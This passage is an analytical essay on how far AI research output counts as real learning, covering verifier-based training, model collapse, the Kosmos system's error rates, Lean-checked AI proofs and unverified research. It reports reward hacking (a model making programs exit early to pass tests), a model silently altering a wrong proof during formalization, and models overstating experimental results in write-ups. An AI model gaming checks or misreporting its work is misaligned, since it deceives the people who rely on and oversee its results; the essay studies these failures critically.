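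Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an estimate for each side of the dispute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to measure how the mix of computing power and staff changed with the relative price of the two. Their baseline estimate of this elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would mean that thought could replace experiments very easily. Their alternative estimate was −0.10, effectively zero, which would mean that extra thought is useless without extra chips.

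The two estimates differ in what they count as an experiment. The baseline includes all the computing power a company uses for research. The alternative assumes that an experiment teaches little unless it uses a model close to full size, so it adjusts for the growth of the largest models. If a company has ten times as many chips but its best model also takes ten times as much computation to train, it can run no more full-sized experiments than before. Four companies over ten years are also a small sample from which to forecast a workforce of millions of copies.

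Forethought doesn't expect data shortages to prevent an intelligence explosion, but it thinks a halt in the growth of training runs could very plausibly block one. It accepts that past progress needed exponential growth in computing power for experiments, and that some improvements work better in larger models. If training runs stopped growing, software might improve only half as fast. Forethought's forecast depends on *r*, roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up by itself if *r* is above 1. If *r* were 1.5 and this effect halved it to 0.75, progress would slow down instead.

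METR's results are hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero. If AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress while computing power grew no faster than before, extra thought must have helped, unless AI achieved the doubling by making each experiment use fewer chips. But a doubling is weak evidence about later gains because it is compatible with very different limits. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 would cap progress at five times its former pace, while an elasticity of 1 would impose no cap. AI 2027's multiplier of 4 requires an elasticity of at least 0.67, and its multiplier of 50 requires at least 0.85. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so the evidence that would best narrow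 the range is not public.

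## Verified and unverified learning

A researcher who spends a year developing a false theory has done a year of work, but she learns something from it only when she finds the mistake. Until then she is worse off than when she started, because she believes something untrue and may build on it. Likewise, the years of output from a million copies of a model count as years of learning only to the extent that the results are true, and false results do harm unless there is some way to identify them.

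### Training against a verifier

A verifier is a procedure that determines whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker, a program's tests or the rules of a game. With a verifier, a developer can train a model without showing it how to solve the problems. The model attempts each problem many times, and the verifier scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely.

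Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a simple version of this method. If attempt *i* gets a score *r<sub>i</sub>* of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the strength of the adjustment is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right. If each right attempt scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. Each right attempt therefore gets a weight of +1.73, which makes it more likely in future, and each wrong one gets −0.58, which makes it less likely. This kind of training raised a model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%.

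If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts on average, the chance is 0.16%. Practice on problems far beyond a model's ability therefore adds years of experience but almost no learning, even with a perfect verifier.

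### When the check lets mistakes through

Most checks sometimes pass a wrong answer. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a bug, and a wrong argument can end in the right number. Suppose a check passes every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. How far a developer can trust a pass then depends on how hard the problem is for the model:

| Model's success rate | Right answers passed, per 1,000 attempts | Wrong answers passed | Share of passes that are right |
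|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| 10% | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 5% |

So a check that works well on routine problems can be nearly useless at the edge of what the model can do, where there is most to learn. Training also makes the 2% grow, because once the model produces a kind of wrong answer that passes, the algorithm reinforces it as if it were correct.

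*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that, while being trained to write programs, found it could make a program exit before all the tests had run. The system counted this as a pass, and the trick spread through the model's training. Cursor's Composer, a commercial model, learned to issue broken commands because its developers discarded the examples that contained them. DeepSeek's researchers avoided using a second neural network to judge their model's reasoning, partly because they expected the model to learn to fool it.

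### Learning from unchecked output

A developer short of data can also train a model on unchecked text written by a model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of a small language model, each on the previous one's output. Rare material disappeared first, and then the text became nonsense. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original human text in each generation's training data.

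*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) explains why the original data helps so much. In a simple statistical model, if each generation trains only on the output of the one before, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the tenth has ten times the error of the first. If each generation instead trains on all the data so far, including the original, the tenth has 1.55 times the error of the first, and no later generation exceeds 1.64 times. Keeping the old data prevents a collapse, but the error never falls below that of the first generation, so the later rounds of training add nothing to what the model has learned about the world.

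A model can try to check its own answers by majority vote. Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for giving whichever answer was most common among its own attempts. At first its mathematics improved nearly as much as it would have with rewards based on the correct answers, because the most common answer is often right. With longer training, it learned to produce matching answers regardless of the question, and its accuracy collapsed. Voting helped the model use ability it already had, but couldn't correct a mistake that most attempts shared.

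### Kosmos and its six months

Kosmos, a research system that Edison Scientific released in November 2025, is a rare case where a conversion into human time came with a published error rate. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a question. It works in cycles of up to ten parallel tasks, some analysing the data and others searching the literature. It adds the results to a shared record that guides the next cycle. After at most 12 hours, it writes three or four reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report an average of 166 data analyses, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers per run.

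Seven scientists who had used the system estimated that they would have needed an average of 6.14 months to reach the same findings as a 20-cycle run. At the 174 working hours a month that Mitchener and colleagues use, that is about 1,070 hours, or 89 hours of research for each hour of a 12-hour run. Two of the system's makers, Rodriques and Hinks (2025), write in an announcement also called *Kosmos* that they were very sceptical when they first got this result, and that people's estimates of time saved are always suspect.

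The company therefore made a second estimate from the amount of work in a run. It assumed that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do one data analysis:

- 1,500 papers at 15 minutes each take 375 hours.
- 166 analyses at two hours each take 332 hours.

The 707 hours come to about 4.1 months of work. But this estimate is based on what Kosmos did, and a scientist might have reached the same findings without reading all 1,500 papers. Rodriques and Hinks also point to three findings that people had already made, each of which took about four months, though they acknowledge that the scientists may not have worked on them full time. The original work on one of these findings was online before Kosmos's language models finished training, so the models may have seen it.

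These estimates come from interested parties, since Edison Scientific sells Kosmos at $200 a run and some of the academics who worked with it co-wrote the paper. The estimates also grow more slowly than the running time. Going from 5 cycles to 20 roughly doubled the estimated months, or about 0.6 months per cycle for the first five and 0.2 for each of the rest. Rodriques and Hinks say that longer runs are more likely to follow spurious correlations, and that beyond some length a run might even lose value.

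To measure accuracy, the company took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to judge them. The experts didn't see the code or papers behind a statement. They marked it as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages:

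| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate for that type could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Even so, Kosmos seems weakest at drawing conclusions, which are what a scientist most wants from it. Mitchener and colleagues think it tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. In one run on data from the brains of cooled mice, it correctly found that the chemistry of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, had changed most. It then ruled out one explanation for the change, although the data showed only how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was making it.

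### Subtracting the mistakes

The six-month estimate can be corrected for the error rate. A run that writes four reports of 25 claims each makes 100 claims, of which about 79 are true. If every claim is worth the same, the true ones represent 4.9 of the 6.14 months. The reports don't mark which claims are false, and Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably identify them, so a person has to check all 100. At two hours per claim, the company's own figure for one analysis, checking takes 200 hours, or 1.15 months. Subtracting that time leaves 3.7 months.

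The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Starting estimate | Share of value in true claims | Left after 2 hours' checking per claim | Left after 8 hours' checking per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.14 months | 79.4% | 3.7 months | 0.3 months |
| 4.1 months | 79.4% | 2.1 months | −1.3 months |
| 6.14 months | 57.9% | 2.4 months | −1.0 months |
| 4.1 months | 57.9% | 1.2 months | −2.2 months |

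The last two rows apply if the value of a run lies in its interpretations. A negative number means checking everything takes longer than doing the research by hand.

This calculation underestimates Kosmos in some ways. Human research also contains mistakes, which a fair comparison would subtract from the human side, and the seven scientists may already have allowed for claims they didn't believe. A scientist who wants to build on ten claims can also check just those ten. But the calculation overestimates Kosmos where claims depend on one another. If a conclusion needs five claims to be true, each has a 79.4% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the conclusion holds only 32% of the time.

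Checking becomes a much bigger problem at the scale of Steinhardt's forecast. In the example, 1,070 hours of machine research need 200 hours of checking at the lower rate. If 2,500 years of thinking a day needed checking in the same proportion, about 500,000 experts would have to work eight hours every day. A developer who wanted to learn that fast would need to automate the checking.

### Proofs that a computer can check

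Mathematics has such a check, and Steinhardt expected it to be among the fields AI would speed up most, partly because "we know when a theorem has been proved". He predicted that models in 2030 would outperform most professional mathematicians and could produce ten times the profession's annual output every few days.

The check usually runs in Lean, a programming language that can express both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. This check is mechanical, so how convincing a step looks has no effect on the result.

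In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which NPR priced at $6 million to $10 million. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours, according to a passage from OpenAI quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

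These figures support several very different conversions:

| What is counted | Years |
|---|---|
| Time from the first agents to the proof | 0.01 |
| Time the problem had been open | about 90 |
| Running time of 10,000 agents for 88 hours | 100 |
| Tokens written, at 500 a minute | 495 |
| Tokens written on every problem OpenAI tried | 1,140 |

If all the agents ran throughout, each wrote at almost exactly five times human thinking speed, as Steinhardt had predicted for 2030. A full count of the tokens should include the last row, because OpenAI also used about 170 billion on other famous problems in the same effort. None of the rows measures learning. The verifier confirms that the agents produced a true theorem, and it would have done so if they had needed a tenth of the tokens or ten times as many.

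### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

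Checking it took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
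4. The proof is valid according to Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

A proof that appeared on the same day shows how unusual this speed is. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and Torres notes that another mathematician had been reading it for months. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

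### Why a 167-year-old problem is not 167 years of learning

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) takes its title from results like these. The word "days" is wrong, at least for the Riemann hypothesis. The article itself says that Alpöge and Claude worked on it for roughly six weeks, and Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine report describes months of repeated work guided by an expert.

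Counting the centuries a problem stayed open as years of work is a bigger mistake, because a problem's age is a poor measure of how much work people did on it. Someone who finds a letter that has been lost for 167 years hasn't spent 167 years searching. Many mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis at once in some periods, so the human effort may add up to far more than 167 years. It may also be much less if one counts only the work that led towards this proof.

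The proof builds on a large part of that human effort. The mathematician Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a first look, it seems to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Most of that work didn't exist in 1859, or even in 1959, and Claude had learned it from what people wrote. Alpöge and Claude added the last stretch, so calling their contribution 167 years of learning credits them with everyone else's learning too. The Navier–Stokes result raises the same issue over a shorter period, since mathematicians were already close. Martin Hairer, one of the field's leading figures, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next of the great prize problems to be solved.

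Mathematicians also learned a great deal over those years that had little to do with whether the hypothesis was true. They invented methods while failing to prove it and used them elsewhere. Tao (2026) made this argument about Navier–Stokes in September 2026, a few days before OpenAI's announcement. Engineers already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work, and a proof either way would not change those simulations much. The problem was valuable mainly because solving it should have produced ideas for the next round of research. He worried that a solution generated mostly by AI could arrive in a form that ruined the problem as a source of those ideas.

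### Proofs that nobody yet understands

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but found the 166-page paper nearly unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

A checked proof that nobody understands is still knowledge of a kind. Mathematicians have published many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of them now hold without that condition. Mathematicians can use these theorems without understanding the proof. But a person who knows only that the hypothesis is true can't adapt the argument to another problem or see why it fails somewhere else. So far, the proof has produced knowledge but hardly improved anyone's understanding.

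Tao ranked three of November's AI-assisted results by how far people had "digested" them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, came in a form people can read. A new Navier–Stokes proof had a clear overall strategy but its writing needed more work, and the Riemann proof ranked last.

Simplifying and explaining a proof may itself be quick. VentureBeat reports that by late November, Luke Sernau and collaborators had rewritten the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, some 220 times shorter than the original. An estimate of years of work based on lines of code on 20 November would therefore have fallen by a factor of 220 within days, although the theorem was the same. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide for human readers. As of 22 November, the guide reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proved none of them outright,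 so readers still had to rely on the Lean code for the core of the argument. According to Torres's summary of his reaction, however, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

### What a passing check covers

A reader who wants to learn from an AI's proof will usually read the written version, which the kernel hasn't checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a wrong proof, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), but the proof had squared the wrong factor. The model used the right factors without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A student who took this as confirmation of her own argument would have learned something false.

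They found similar gaps in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the paper claims a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean code proves a weaker bound that requires five. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't say that the paper is wrong. They conclude that the written argument needs the same scrutiny as any other.

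A formal statement can also fail to match the intended claim. This was not a risk for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had agreed on its wording in Lean beforehand. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ in difficulty. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted by VentureBeat, the match between its Lean statements and the informal claims "was judged only by AI readers". The proofs passed Lean's check, but someone still has to make sure that a new statement expresses the intended claim.

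### Research without a clean check

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean. In November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. According to VentureBeat, he worked on it with GPT-6 Astra over roughly 400 million tokens. At Steinhardt's rate, that equals a year and a half of unbroken human thought. Physicists dispute the proposal and nobody has verified it, so it could represent anything from a breakthrough to no learning at all.

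AI research falls between verified and unverified learning, because experiments can show whether a new training method works, but they cost money. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models came closer without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

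Both of the original models overstated their results in their write-ups, which Epoch AI could tell because it had measured the gains. Someone with only the write-ups would have thought the models made more progress than they did, and other copies trained on those write-ups would have learned the exaggeration. The percentages also don't convert directly into time. The first 15% of an improvement may be much easier to find than the rest, so it needn't represent 15% of the time the human inventors spent.

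An experiment can't settle which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests this judgement by asking a model to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. In a rerun by Sarah Wang in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These models are much better at mathematics than their predecessors, so progress where answers can be checked has not carried over to this test.

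A judge that is right 60% of the time would be a poor verifier, because 40 of every 100 choices it made would train a model in the wrong direction. A majority vote among 101 such judges would be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may be hardly better than one. Human experts would be slow and expensive, and *TASTE* estimates that even they would disagree with the labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs.
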